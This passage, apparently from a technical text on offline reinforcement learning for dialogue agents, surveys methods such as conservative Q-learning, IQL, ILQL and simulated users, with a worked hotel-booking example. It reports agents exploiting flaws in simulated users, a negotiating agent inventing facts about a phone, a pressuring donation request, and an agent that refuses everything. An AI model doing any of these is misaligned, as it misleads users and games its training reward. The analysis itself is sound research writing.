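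During training, CHAI calculates the target for each Q-value from a handful of proposed messages a₁, …, a_N:

target = r(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [ max over i of Q(s′, aᵢ) ]

The maximum covers only messages that the fine-tuned language model proposes, so an absurd string with an inflated value cannot enter the calculation. The average covers the buyer's possible replies, weighting unusually generous buyers by how often they appear in the log. In use, the program combines five proposed messages with five proposed prices and scores all 25 combinations. It then picks one at random, favouring high scores, because always picking the highest made the agent's replies too uniform.

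Verma and colleagues also tried two additional forms of pessimism. One comes from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and adds a penalty to the training loss:

α × [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over logged actions ]

The first term is large whenever any action has a high value, whether or not anyone took it. The second term pushes the values of logged actions back up. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is very unlikely to exceed its true value. They assume that the log is a fair sample of the environment where the agent will work.

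The other addition, behaviour regularisation, applies to prices. A small network proposes the next price, and a KL penalty keeps its proposals close to what sellers in the log typically proposed after the same previous offer.

Each agent negotiated 200 times with each of five simulated buyers:

| Seller | Deals accepted | Average revenue, as a share of the asking price |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, proposals only | 81.9% | 0.65 |
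| CHAI with the conservative penalty | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI with behaviour regularisation | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Language model alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Best earlier agent | 80.4% | 0.66 |

Most of the gain over the language model came from scoring proposals with a Q-function, and the choice of penalty mattered much less. The best earlier agent earned about the same revenue, but it depended on hand-written categories of bargaining moves.

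Sixteen people also bargained with the simplest version of CHAI. They gave it 15.84 out of 20 for fluency, coherence, staying on topic and human likeness, compared with 12.84 for the language model alone. These ratings do not show whether CHAI judged real buyers correctly.

One of the published conversations suggests where the conservative penalty might not help. A buyer asked about a used iPhone, and CHAI answered that it had owned the phone for just a month and had bought it new from an Apple store. The advertisement mentions neither fact. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the reward doesn't encourage CHAI to be truthful. The log made the problem worse because the crowd workers never received a phone, so no seller could lose money by inventing an answer, however often sellers did so. The penalty has no effect on this harm because the log doesn't record it.

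### Averaging over replies and choosing among actions

CHAI still has to score messages generated by a language model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, which learns values without evaluating any action outside the log. It estimates the value of the best logged action with an expectile, a kind of lopsided average.

The average of a set of numbers is the value m that minimises the sum of the squared differences from m. An expectile minimises the same sum, but with each squared difference weighted by τ for numbers above m and by 1 − τ for numbers below it. At τ = 0.5 it equals the average, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the largest number in the set.

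It would be simple to apply the expectile directly to everything that follows an action. The training loss would then be

L(Q) = average of L_τ( r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where L_τ is the lopsided squared error, and a′ is the agent's next logged action. Kostrikov and colleagues reject this version. A high target may mean that the agent had a good action available, but it may also come from a "lucky" sample in which the environment happened to move to a good state.

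On the hotel's complete log, this rejected version goes wrong. GUESS returns 1 half the time, 0.7 in 15 per cent of cases and 0 in 35 per cent. For τ = 0.9, the expectile m is where the weighted shortfalls and excesses balance:

0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − m) = 0.1 × [ 0.15 × (m − 0.7) + 0.35 × m ]

The solution is m = 0.921. This exceeds the value of ASK, which stays at 0.8, so the agent guesses, even though the log is complete and guests correct only 30 per cent of wrong dates. It does so because the unequal weights count each lucky guess nine times as much as each disappointing one.

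IQL splits the calculation in two:

L(V) = average of L_τ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

L(Q) = average of ( r(s, a) + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a) )²

The first loss applies the expectile to the agent's own logged actions in state s. The second is an ordinary squared error, so Q(s, a) becomes a plain average over whatever the user does next. For the hotel, GUESS has a Q-value of 0.605 at any τ. The expectile affects only V, the value of receiving an ambiguous request:

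| τ | GUESS, with the expectile over outcomes | GUESS in IQL | V in IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 0.703 |
| 0.7 | 0.763 | 0.605 | 0.742 |
| 0.9 | 0.921 | 0.605 | 0.781 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.605 | 0.798 |

In the last column, V approaches 0.8, the value of the better action. This optimism is justified because the agent controls whether it asks, though not whether the guest meant the 12th. The split follows the same principle as Levine's remedy of holding the user's behaviour fixed.

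The rejected version would fail only when τ is above about 0.75, because only then does it select GUESS. The value of 0.7 in the sample code of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* would therefore be safe here, but only by chance. With other returns the threshold would change, and a developer would not know its value.

Even in the correct version, a high τ has a drawback. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action in the log, but their proof concerns exact values. When the values are estimated, a high τ also gives more weight to estimates that are too high by chance. On standard offline benchmarks, which do not involve dialogue, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ reduced IQL's total return by 16.2 per cent.

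After its value estimates converge, IQL trains a policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each one by exp( β( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) ). At β = 10, the hotel's agent guesses 12 per cent of the time, the same as under Levine's remedy.

### Implicit Q-learning for language models

Snell and colleagues adapted the method to language models and called the result implicit language Q-learning, or ILQL. It predicts Q and V after every token, from the full conversation up to that point. Instead of training a new policy, it adjusts the probabilities of a model π_β that imitates the log:

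π(a | h) ∝ π_β(a | h) × exp( β( Q(h, a) − V(h) ) )

Here h is the conversation so far and a is the next token. The developer can change β without retraining. An imitation model always leaves a little probability on tokens that make no sense, and those tokens' Q-values may be badly wrong. ILQL therefore adds a small conservative penalty, which for tokens is the same calculation as the usual language model training loss.

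One of its tests depended directly on predicting another speaker. The agent asked questions about a hidden picture, a second model answered them, and the agent lost a point for every turn in which its dialogue did not yet identify the picture. In a harder version, it lost two points whenever the answer was "yes" or "no". The agent could not avoid the penalty by avoiding those words itself. It had to avoid questions that would lead the other speaker to use them. A third version also penalised uninformative answers such as "I can't tell":

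| Method | Standard | Yes/no penalty | Wider penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One round of improvement on the log's values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

The methods barely differed on the standard task, which the recorded questioners already did well. ILQL's advantage grew when the reward changed so that the recorded behaviour was poor. With the yes/no penalty, a Decision Transformer scored −6.70, a token-level form of conservative Q-learning scored −7.32, and Ψ-learning scored −10.05.

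Another test used four million Reddit comments, with a reward of 10 for a comment that received a positive number of votes and 0 for one that didn't. Votes depend partly on who happens to read a comment, so a filter keeps some comments that were merely lucky. Filtered fine-tuning scored 7.06 and ILQL 9.83, based on votes predicted by a trained model. Averaging out luck probably doesn't fully explain ILQL's higher score, since the method with a single round of improvement also averages and scored only 6.23.

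These experiments used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the main comparisons involved no human participants. They are good evidence that a value-based method can learn which messages lead to which replies, but they did not test what happens when the people in the logged dialogues are more helpful than the people the agent will meet.

### When each conversation happens only once

The plain average in IQL keeps an agent from mistaking a lucky outcome for a good message only if the log contains several outcomes to average. After a few turns, nearly every conversation is unique, so the log has only one message and one reply for each exact state.

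In Kumar and colleagues' analysis, the sampling error for an action in a state shrinks with the square root of the number of times that action occurs in that state. The returns from GUESS have a standard deviation of 0.46. The average of 2,000 guesses in the same state has a standard error of about 0.01, but if each guess occurs in a different state, the standard error of each state's estimate is still 0.46.

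The network therefore has to treat similar conversations alike. If it gives nearly the same value to every guess that follows a request "for Friday", that value will be close to 0.605. A large network can instead memorise the log by assigning 1 to each correct guess and 0 to each unnoticed error. This lowers its training error, but its values no longer average over users.

Suppose Q has memorised the outcomes while V still treats all ambiguous requests alike. At τ = 0.9, V rises from 0.781 to 0.901 because the expectile again gives more weight to lucky outcomes. A policy then trained with IQL's exponential weights at β = 10 guesses 79 per cent of the time, the same rate as if each conversation were weighted by its own exponentiated return. Training with IQL's formulas therefore still produces the risk-seeking policy they were meant to prevent.

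A developer can test whether the value network has memorised outcomes by comparing the average Q-value of guesses that turned out right with that of guesses that turned out wrong, first in the training conversations and then in conversations kept out of training. When the agent guesses, only real clues in the conversation can indicate whether the guess is right, so a wide gap that appears only in the training conversations means that the network has memorised outcomes. Stopping training earlier or using a smaller value network should then help.

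A network that is too simple has the opposite problem. CHAI's Q-function takes as input an average of the language model's internal representations of the conversation and has only two layers of 256 units. It probably memorises less than a full language model would, but it might also miss the difference between "Friday" and "Friday 12 June", and so assign the same value to a risky guess and an action that requires no guessing.

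### Values in the model's own words

Later methods make more use of a language model's pretraining. Q-SFT, which Joey Hong, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine published in 2024, turns Q-learning into a modified form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model's token probabilities serve as value estimates.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the numerical value estimate with text. One language model performs every step, with a different prompt for each. It first writes a short summary predicting how the conversation will go after a given message. The training target for this summary combines the turn that actually came next with the model's prediction of what follows that turn. This is a Bellman equation in words, since each prediction is trained on the prediction one step later. The model then reads k predicted futures, writes a critique of the message,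 and uses the critique to revise it. Training teaches the model to produce the revised message directly.

In this method, the average over users depends on k, the number of predicted futures given to the model. With twenty predicted futures for a guess at the hotel date, about ten would show the wrong date, and the critique could recommend asking. The experiments used k = 1, and a single accurate prediction would show the right date half the time, leaving no basis in those cases for a critique of guessing. Hong and colleagues found k = 1 sufficient for their tasks but note that more random environments may need a larger k.

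The main tests were the game of 20 Questions and τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a user, makes changes in a database and scores 1 only if the final entries are right and it has broken no company rule. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, played the user. The trained models in this table all started from QwQ-32B, an open model from the same year, and PPO and GRPO are two common methods that learn from fresh conversations:

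| Method | 20 Questions, games won | τ-bench, retail | τ-bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted only | 30.2% | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 22.0% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| PPO | 24.0% | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, fresh conversations | 32.1% | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic, half stored conversations | 30.8% | 0.58 | 0.41 |

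Copying successful conversations again gave the worst results among the trained models. The written critiques helped most in 20 Questions and only a little in the airline tasks. They predicted success less accurately than a conventional numerical value estimate, explaining 33 per cent of the variation in retail outcomes compared with the estimate's 41 per cent. Their advantage seems to be that they show the agent how to improve a message.

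For all of these agents, at least half of each training batch consisted of new conversations with the simulated user, which could expose an agent's mistaken predictions about that user. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work offline. With only a fixed log, a mistaken prediction about users would go into the target summaries and nothing would correct it.

### Plentiful evidence that is wrong

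Everything so far has used the hotel's complete log. The filtered export, which left out most of the unnoticed errors, contains 1,333 guesses with an average return of 0.908. Suppose it also contains all 2,000 questions, each with a return of 0.8. GUESS then makes up 40 per cent of the data.

Methods that check for scarce data will not detect any problem with GUESS, because the standard error of its average is about 0.005. A cautious developer might subtract three standard errors, which leaves 0.892, but would have to subtract more than twenty to bring GUESS down to the value of ASK.

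KL-control makes matters worse. With the export's own proportions as the reference policy and a temperature of 0.1, the odds of guessing become

(0.40 / 0.60) × exp( (0.908 − 0.8) / 0.1 ) ≈ 1.96

and the agent guesses 66 per cent of the time. IQL with β = 10 gives the same answer, because its policy has the same form.

The conservative penalty has a simple form when there is one decision and plenty of data. The estimated value of a policy is

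(average return according to the log) − α Σ π(a) × ( π(a) / π_β(a) − 1 )

where π_β(a) is now the share of action a in the log. The penalty is large when the policy favours something that the log seldom contains. With α = 0.02, always guessing loses only 0.03 and ends up at 0.878, while always asking ends up at 0.787. The policy with the highest estimate always guesses.

| Policy trained on the export | Share of guesses | Return with real guests |
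|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 40% | 0.722 |
| KL-control at temperature 0.1, or IQL with β = 10 | 66% | 0.671 |
| Conservative penalty, α = 0.02 | 100% | 0.605 |

Each step away from imitation raises the return predicted from the export but lowers the real return. Plain imitation slightly improves on the old assistant's return of 0.7025 because the filter removed guesses but no questions.

Raising α above about 0.13 would make always asking look better than always guessing, but this would be because questions are more common in the export, not because the method had learned anything about guests. If the old assistant had guessed more often than it asked, a larger α would have favoured guessing. Kumar and colleagues warn that their method may overestimate the values of actions that are common in the log, since the second term of the penalty pushes those values up.

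Using several networks does not solve the problem either. In *Reward-on-the-Line*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a group of Q-networks and measure how often they prefer the same message, both on their training domain and on others. They derive a slope k and an intercept b from the relation between the two agreement rates, then multiply every training reward by k and add b to the last one. Networks trained on the hotel's export would agree with one another about GUESS, because the same failures would be missing from all their training data. The adjustment would not change the agent's choice anyway. Without discounting, as in the team's setting, it turns a return R into kR + b, which keeps the actions in the same order for any positive k.

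The method did slightly better than the alternatives in the team's tests. On the Craigslist negotiations, it scored 0.72 for choosing messages close to a reference, against 0.70 for conservative Q-learning and 0.66 for Q-learning without a penalty. Since rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies, the gain probably comes from how training proceeds. The reference messages came from negotiations that had ended near the buyer's target price. A high score therefore means an agent resembles buyers who succeeded, some of them because the seller gave in easily.

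### What too much caution costs

Pessimism about rare actions can also preserve a bad habit. Suppose the old assistant guessed in 95 per cent of cases and asked in only 5 per cent, and the hotel's log is complete and accurate. The averages are still 0.605 for guessing and 0.8 for asking, so the agent should always ask.

With α = 0.02, the conservative penalty lowers the value of always asking by 0.38, to 0.42, and the value of always guessing by about 0.001. The policy with the highest penalised value still guesses 72 per cent of the time, and KL-control at a temperature of 0.1 guesses 73 per cent. Both improve on the old assistant, but neither is close to the right policy. The supposedly cautious agent takes more risks with guests, because caution here means behaving like an assistant that relied on them to notice its errors.

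More data can reduce this drawback. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their guarantee shrinks as the log grows, and in this example any α below about 0.005 lets the agent ask every time. On the filtered export, however, lowering α only removes the last thing that keeps the agent from guessing.

In simulated control tasks, *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed an expert's recordings with random behaviour and found that conservative Q-learning got worse as the random share grew. The explanation is probably the same, since more random behaviour makes the expert's actions rarer in the log, and a penalty on departing from the log then weighs more heavily against them. The paper proposes a method that sets a tolerance for departures from the logged policy and becomes more conservative as that tolerance is lowered.

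The evidence from dialogue is less clear. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management* (Gupta, Chow and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built from several specialised language models, or experts, each with its own manner, such as empathy or curiosity. The experts propose messages, and a dialogue manager trained offline chooses from 50 candidates instead of an almost unlimited range of sentences. In the experiments, a language model played the user for five turns, and the reward was the positive tone of its replies.

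The first experiment used a single general model to propose messages and compared ways of training the manager. In these results, the value-based managers also used a learned prediction of the user's next reply:

| Training method | Reddit conversations | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 4.25 | 1.47 |
| Lower of two Q-functions | 4.13 | 0.36 |
| Lowest of several Q-functions, by dropout | 4.06 | 0.21 |
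| KL penalty | 3.69 | −0.07 |
| Immediate reward only | 4.3 | 1.3 |

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the dropout and KL methods were too conservative. The table is consistent with this, but without the prediction of the user's reply, all four value-based methods did far worse and their order changed. A manager that looked only at the next reply did about as well as IQL, and Gupta and colleagues concede that the offline methods may not have helped with planning at all. Methods designed for the set of experts did better, reaching 4.65 on Reddit and 3.62 on film dialogue. Both returns exceed 3.36, the maximum for five rewards of at most 1 at the stated discount of 0.8, so the published figures are probably undiscounted.

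Excessive pessimism can be easy to recognise in conversation. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that answers every request with "I can't assist with that." An agent that keeps guessing dates because its predecessor did is harder to spot, since its messages look normal and most of its guests don't complain.

The developer still has to choose α, β or the temperature, and the choice matters. In Snell and colleagues' yes/no task, the scores of token-level conservative Q-learning had a standard deviation of 1.98 across settings, compared with 0.46 for ILQL. If the developer tries several settings and keeps the one that scores best on held-out conversations from the same export, that will be the setting that guesses most, because those conversations are missing the same failures as the training data.

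## Training against a model of the user

The methods described so far learn only from replies that users wrote. A developer can instead build a model of the user and train the agent against it. The agent can then try messages that no recorded agent sent and get a reply to each, still without contact with people during training. The developer can set and measure the user model's correction rate, but can also get it wrong.

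### Users built from rules

Before language models could play a user convincingly, many developers used agenda-based simulators. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) introduced the design as a way to train an agent without any dialogue data. The simulated user has a goal, such as a cheap restaurant in the north of town, and an agenda of things to say. *The Hidden Agenda User Simulation Model* (Schatzmann and Young, 2009) represents the agenda as a stack. Rules push items onto the stack as the conversation develops and pop items off to produce the user's next turn.

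At first, developers set the rules' parameters by hand, and *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* describes training them on real dialogues as the next step. But hand-set values remained common. In the simulator from *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019), hand-written rules and probabilities determine, for example, whether a simulated user who has received a recommendation moves on or asks for another option.

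Whether a rule-based simulated user always corrects a misunderstood request depends on its rules. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated user for booking cinema tickets. When the agent announces that it is ready to book, the program compares the booking with the user's constraints, so it never misses a wrong film. But the announcement also ends the conversation, so the simulated user can't correct the error, and the wrong booking counts as a failure.

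Under that rule, the hotel's GUESS would return 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it would be worth 0.5 and the agent would learn to ask. Suppose the rule still assumed that the guest notices every error, but let the guest object and the agent rebook. The correction rate would then be 1, GUESS would be worth 0.85, and the agent would learn to guess.

### Users fitted to a log

A simulator can also learn its behaviour from recorded conversations. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on 1,609 dialogues between people and a restaurant recommendation system. At each turn, the network's input marks which of the user's constraints the system has just got wrong. These marks are always accurate, but the network learns from the transcripts whether people object. The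 simulator should therefore correct the system about as often as the recorded users did, and reproduce any bias in the recordings.

The one exception was after a change of goal, for instance when no restaurant matched the original request. The team's agenda-based simulator always stated its new request in these cases, so to make the comparison fair, the team resampled the learned simulator's reply whenever it didn't do the same. Both simulators therefore stated their new requests more often than the people in the log did.

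The team trained five policies against each simulator and tested them all against both. The table gives the average success rates:

| Policies trained against | Tested with the rule-based user | Tested with the learned user |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based user | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Learned user | 94.0% | 96.6% |

The policies trained against a rule-based user had almost perfect scores until they were tested with a different simulated user. In tests with people, the difference between these policies and those trained against a learned user was much smaller. Two policies trained against the learned user succeeded in 91.8 and 93.4 per cent of 250 conversations each, compared with 90.0 and 88.5 per cent for two trained against the rule-based user. The participants judged success themselves, so a conversation could count as a success if they didn't notice the agent's mistake.

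Policies trained for longer against the learned user did worse with the rule-based one. Their average success rate with it was 97.3 per cent after 1,000 practice conversations, but 94.0 per cent after 4,000. Kreyssig and colleagues suspect that the policies had begun to exploit the learned simulator's shortcomings. Li and colleagues had warned two years earlier that an agent can learn the loopholes in a fitted user model and record successes that are not real.

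A simulator that is right on average can still have errors that the agent learns to exploit. Suppose the hotel's agent can word its guess in three ways, and real guests correct 70 per cent of wrong dates whichever it uses. The simulated guest corrects 45, 70 or 95 per cent, depending on the wording, for an average of 70 per cent. Training steers the agent to the third wording, for which the simulated value of GUESS is 0.8325, so the agent stops asking questions. With real guests, the value is only 0.745. A developer who compares only the overall correction rates will miss the error, so the comparison has to cover the messages that the trained agent prefers.

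### Language models in the role of the user

Developers now usually prompt a general-purpose language model to play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared such simulators with people on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

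The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, reaching 77.8 per cent with the easiest. These simulated customers volunteered details early and stayed courteous when things went wrong. GPT-4o, for instance, used a polite expression in 49.0 per cent of its turns, compared with 15.3 per cent for people. Three words or fewer made up the whole turn in 1.0 per cent of its turns, compared with 29.0 per cent for people.

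To score each simulator, the team compared its rate M for each habit with the human rate H:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o's politeness scores 48 on this scale. The team averaged such scores within four groups of habits, then combined the averages with two other scores. The first, adapted from *Lost in Simulation* (2026), measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The second measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match human ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100 overall, compared with 92.7 for groups of people compared with one another.

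Stronger models have appeared since, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models did not reliably simulate users more faithfully, except within OpenAI's GPT series. More detailed instructions did not help either. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but also showed less emotion and twice as much uncertainty as people do. Its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

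The study does not measure how often users correct the agent's errors. Its score for reactions to errors counts words such as "useless" and "instead" in all the user's turns, whether or not the agent has made a mistake. Two published conversations about the same task are more informative. In one, the agent brought up the wrong flight reservation, and the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and repeated it. In the other, the agent told GPT-4o that a reservation was not for the trip GPT-4o had described. GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to that reservation anyway.

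Whether training against a simulated user who rarely corrects mistakes makes an agent careful depends on the source of the reward. If the reward comes from comparing the booking with the date the guest wanted, guessing will get its true, low value. If it depends on whether the guest seems content, GUESS will appear to be worth 0.955, as it did when a developer counted every unnoticed error in the log as a success.

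Simulated users tend to rate an agent's manner more generously than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher than the human participants did, by 18 per cent of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. Human judgement isn't a perfect standard either. Participants considered 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check to be successes. In some of these, the agent had rightly refused a request that company policy did not allow, while in others the participant may not have noticed that the final booking was wrong.

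The participants were also role-players, with the biases described earlier, so simulated users could differ from real customers more than the study found.

### How the simulator changes the agent

An unrealistic simulator might still train a good agent. Suh, Raj and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (May 2026) by changing only the simulator. Every assistant started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and was trained with reinforcement learning on simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. One simulator was a larger model told to role-play a user. Another was that larger model fine-tuned on the user turns of about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

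The team then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants at once, choosing the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained against the role-playing model won 50.6 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained against the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1 per cent of its comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3 per cent of those with the assistant trained against the role-playing model.

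Testing the assistants with simulators they had not met in training gave a similar result without human participants. The table gives the judges' average scores out of 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained against role-play | Trained against fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned model | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned model, based on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

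The two trained assistants seem equally good in the top row, the only test a developer with just the role-playing simulator could run. In a similar comparison, where the role-playing simulator opened with real users' first messages, the gap widened as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on.

The team also tried improving the role-playing simulator and measured the results on WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 tasks from real conversations, with a checklist for each answer. Training against the basic role-player raised the share of satisfied checklist items from 51.1 to 53.6 per cent. Using real opening messages raised it to 56.6 per cent and using random personas to 57.7, still below the 61.5 per cent achieved with the fine-tuned simulator. A larger, newer role-playing model brought no significant gain, but a larger fine-tuned simulator raised the share to 64.8 per cent.

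Suh and colleagues explain these results by treating the user as the transition probabilities of the decision process. A role-playing model gives predictable replies, so the assistant trains on only a narrow range of what people do. This explanation fits the evidence, but the experiment did not test whether assistants learn to rely on users to correct them. The participants compared two drafts side by side, which makes faults easier to see than in an ordinary chat. During training, the judges knew what the simulated user really wanted, so an assistant could not earn a high reward just because the user had missed a mistake. A hotel could do the same by giving its judge the date the simulated guest has in mind.

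Fine-tuning the simulator on real users' conversations doesn't stop the assistant from exploiting the simulator's errors. As the assistant changes, it leads conversations into situations that the log does not contain, where the simulator's replies may be unrealistic. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice conversation partway through a real one and simulating only a few turns, so that errors have less time to accumulate. But an assistant trained this way might not learn strategies that take longer to help, such as asking a clarifying question. In the hotel's case, a simulation that stops at the booking confirmation would also leave out the guest's chance to object.

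### Rewriting recorded conversations

A developer can also use a user model to extend a log instead of replacing it. Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, for tasks where the recorded agents seldom succeed. One of their datasets contains 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. The other contains 1,053 conversations in which one person comforts another, who rates the strength of a negative emotion before and after the conversation.

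Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation and picks three places where the agent could have done better, with a better message for each. The program chooses one of the three at random and cuts the conversation off after the new message. The idea is that good moves are easier to find once the other person's reaction is known.
2. A second language model, the forward model, writes the rest of the conversation, including both the agent's and the user's turns.
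3. A prompted language model assigns a reward to the new conversation, guided by a description of the task and some recorded conversations with their true rewards.
4. The program adds the new conversations to the old ones until the dataset is five times its original size, then trains a policy with ILQL, the value-based method described earlier.

The second step matters most for beliefs about users. Many of the prompted models the team tried as the forward model produced users who were too agreeable and too formal, which gave the new conversations a positive bias, so the team fine-tuned the forward model on the real dialogues. Even then, it tended to generate an average user, because the opening of a conversation often reveals little about the user. To add less receptive users, the team trained a "hard" forward model on only the quarter of dialogues with the lowest rewards and used it occasionally.

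Separating the first two steps also keeps knowledge of the original ending from making guesses look reliable. Suppose the assistant in a hotel conversation wrongly booked the 12th. A model given the whole transcript might suggest booking the 19th, because the transcript shows that the guest meant that date. If the same model then rewrote the ending, the guest would probably still want the 19th, and guessing would seem to succeed every time. The forward model receives only the conversation up to the new message, so the guest it simulates might have meant either date.

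The hard model helps less if the log is misleading. In the hotel's complete log of 4,000 requests, the lowest quarter is the 1,000 wrong guesses. A hard model trained on them would make every guess wrong and have guests correct 30 per cent of them, which is the true rate. In the filtered export, the lowest quarter contains all 333 wrong guesses and 500 questions. The simulated guests would still correct 90 per cent of wrong dates, because the failures filtered out of the export are also absent from its lowest quarter.

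Under that hard model, GUESS would be worth 0.63, against 0.908 under a model fitted to the whole export. The agent would start asking only if the hard model supplied more than 39 per cent of the continuations. Asking would be the right choice, but the agent would make it because its value estimates understated its chance of picking the right date. Those estimates would still assume that guests correct nearly every error.

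For the charity task, Hong and colleagues asked 15 people to talk to the agents, three times with each, and to decide how much to give. They also ran 400 conversations per agent with GPT-3.5 as the donor, playing a philanthropic, caring, unfriendly or sceptical person. The table shows the average donation:

| Agent | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted with a list of strategies | $0.51 | $0.40 |
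| Fine-tuned on the best quarter of the original conversations | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Fine-tuned on the best quarter of the extended dataset | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| ILQL on conversations invented from scratch | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| ILQL on the extended dataset | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The method clearly leads with simulated donors, but those were prompted models, the kind the team had found too agreeable to use in training. With real people, its average donation was 5 cents higher than the runner-up's. With 45 conversations per agent, the two averages have standard errors of about 11 and 9 cents, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result for emotional support is somewhat stronger. In that test, also with 15 users, negative emotion fell by an average of 1.7 points, against 1.4 for the best alternative, and users rated the agent's helpfulness at 4.2 out of 5, against 3.4.

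The agents that only copied successful conversations did badly with people who refused. After one refusal, an agent asked for a dollar and added, "Surely that isn't too much to ask?" Hong and colleagues say the agents behaved this way because training only on successes made them too optimistic. The agent trained with ILQL was more likely to address the donor's reasons for doubt.

The conversations invented from scratch come from an earlier method by three of the same researchers, described in *Zero-Shot Goal-Directed Dialogue via RL on Imagined Conversations* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023). The method needs only a description of the task. A language model first lists kinds of people the agent might meet. It then writes whole conversations, with instructions about which kind of person takes part and whether the agent succeeds. Finally, it revises them so that the person reveals information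 gradually and ends in a mood that fits the outcome. Offline reinforcement learning then trains the agent on the revised conversations.

Fixing the outcome in advance guarantees that the data contain failures, but it also lets the instructions partly determine the correction rate. Suppose the hotel's developer used this method and defined success as the right booking. When the agent guessed the date wrongly, the guest would have to correct it in every conversation meant to succeed and miss the error in every one meant to fail. If half of these conversations were meant to succeed, the correction rate would be 0.5, regardless of how often real guests correct errors. The 2024 method avoids this problem because its forward model is trained on real continuations and isn't given the outcome in advance. However, its reward model still scores a transcript, which includes a donation but not a guest's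 later discovery of a wrong booking.

### Penalties for disagreement

If a developer can't be sure that a user model is right, the training program can take the uncertainty into account. One common method fits several models of the environment and lowers the reward wherever they disagree:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ × disagreement(s, a)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. A harsher version ends the episode with a low reward when the uncertainty exceeds a limit. Researchers developed these methods mainly for robots and other control tasks.

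Suppose the hotel fits three user models to different random samples of its filtered export, and they estimate the correction rate at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95. All three models are badly wrong, but their estimates are similar because the same failures are missing from their data, as with Q-networks trained on the export. GUESS then has a value of 0.815, 0.822 or 0.8325, with an average of 0.823 and a standard deviation of 0.007. Subtracting a penalty of one standard deviation leaves GUESS at 0.816, still above the 0.8 for asking. The developer would have to subtract more than three standard deviations to change the decision.

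The penalty works better when the problem is a shortage of data. If the log contained only ten wrong guesses, nine of them corrected, the estimated correction rate would have a standard error of about 0.095. The standard error of the value of GUESS would then be 0.033, so the penalty would lower that value from 0.815 to 0.782, and the agent would ask until it had more evidence.

### Planning for the worst plausible user

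A stricter method chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable model in a set:

maximise over policies ( minimum over models in the set of the expected return )

A robust Markov decision process evaluates a policy by its minimum return over a set of possible user models. If the set contains the true model with probability 1 − δ, the policy's true return will be at least that minimum with at least the same probability.

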